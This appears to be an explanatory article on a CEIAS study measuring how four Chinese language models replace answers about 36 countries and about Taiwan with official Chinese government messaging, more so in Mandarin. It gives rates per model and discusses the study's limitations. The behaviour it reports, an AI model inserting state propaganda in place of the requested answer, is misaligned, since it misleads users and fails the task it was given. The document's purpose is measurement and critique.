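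In English, 551 of the 5,760 answers about the 36 countries, or just under 10%, contained so much about China that it displaced much of the answer. About 68% of those barely dealt with the country the question was about. A country's political system made no more difference than its relations with China. Questions about human rights, political opposition, ethnic minorities and press freedom prompted such answers, while questions about cuisine, geography, education, history and most economic and technological subjects did not.

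The wording of the diverted answers suggests that political training caused them. Official phrases such as "non-interference in internal affairs" and Xi Jinping's slogan about a shared future for mankind recurred across models and countries. A model that knew little about Kenya's opposition would more likely give a vague or mistaken answer about Kenya.

The table gives the percentage of answers in which China substantially displaced the subject. The second and third columns cover the ten worst-affected topics, and the fourth covers only one of them, each country's policy on Taiwan. The last column covers all 40 questions about Taiwan itself.

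| Model | Ten worst topics, English | Ten worst topics, Mandarin | Policy on Taiwan, English | Questions about Taiwan, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 83 | 75 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35 | 75 | 81 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 62 | 42 | 50 |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14 | about 14 | 86 | 97.5 |

The overall averages of 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin cover only the worst quarter of the topics, so they overstate how often a typical question would go wrong. Failure rates also varied greatly between models. Qwen's 14% in English comes mostly from one question about policy on Taiwan, and it averaged about 6% on the other nine topics. When asked how a country treats its political opposition, Kimi failed for 25 of the 36 countries and DeepSeek for 7.

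China's rules apply to all four companies, so the way each company trains its model must also help explain why Kimi drifts so often and Qwen so rarely. CEIAS cites work by the China Media Project on Qwen3, an earlier model from the same family. When researchers got Qwen3 to produce its own guidelines for answering, they called for a positive tone on questions about China but neutrality on the United States, Kenya and Belgium. A model that applies the official line only to China has learned a narrower rule than Kimi seems to have, and Qwen's results suggest that a developer can satisfy the regulator without most of the spillover into other subjects.

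GLM-5 answered almost all the English questions properly but failed on 62% of the worst topics in Mandarin, so most of these failures do not reflect missing knowledge. The same was true of GLM-Z1 in Frank's tests. GLM-5's failures could come from political fine-tuning in Chinese or from Chinese training text, where official phrases often appear alongside these subjects.

Across the four models, 81% of the answers about Taiwan itself contained substantial official messaging. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by saying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. The name "Taiwan" acts as a cue here, as "Tibet" may have in CrowdStrike's prompts. Vals AI found a similar intrusion in routine tasks that touched on politics only in passing.

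The effect is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, even with one answer per question. CEIAS also limited random variation by using the setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, but the results may depend on the one wording used for each question. A computer translated the Mandarin questions, and an awkward translation could read more like official language than the English original. Claude scored the answers on a scale that allows for relevant mentions of China, but relevant mentions are hard to distinguish from intrusive ones when the question is about the South China Sea.

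The use of OpenRouter is the most important limitation, because part of the difference between Kimi and Qwen could come from their hosts. CrowdStrike and Hirundo avoided this problem by running the models themselves. Repeating the country-swap test this way would show how much of the drift comes from the models.

CEIAS also measured only whether official messaging intruded, so it would have counted a false answer about Kenya as a success if the answer didn't mention China. Its clean results on history and economics show that the models stayed on the subject, but the facts in those answers still need checking.
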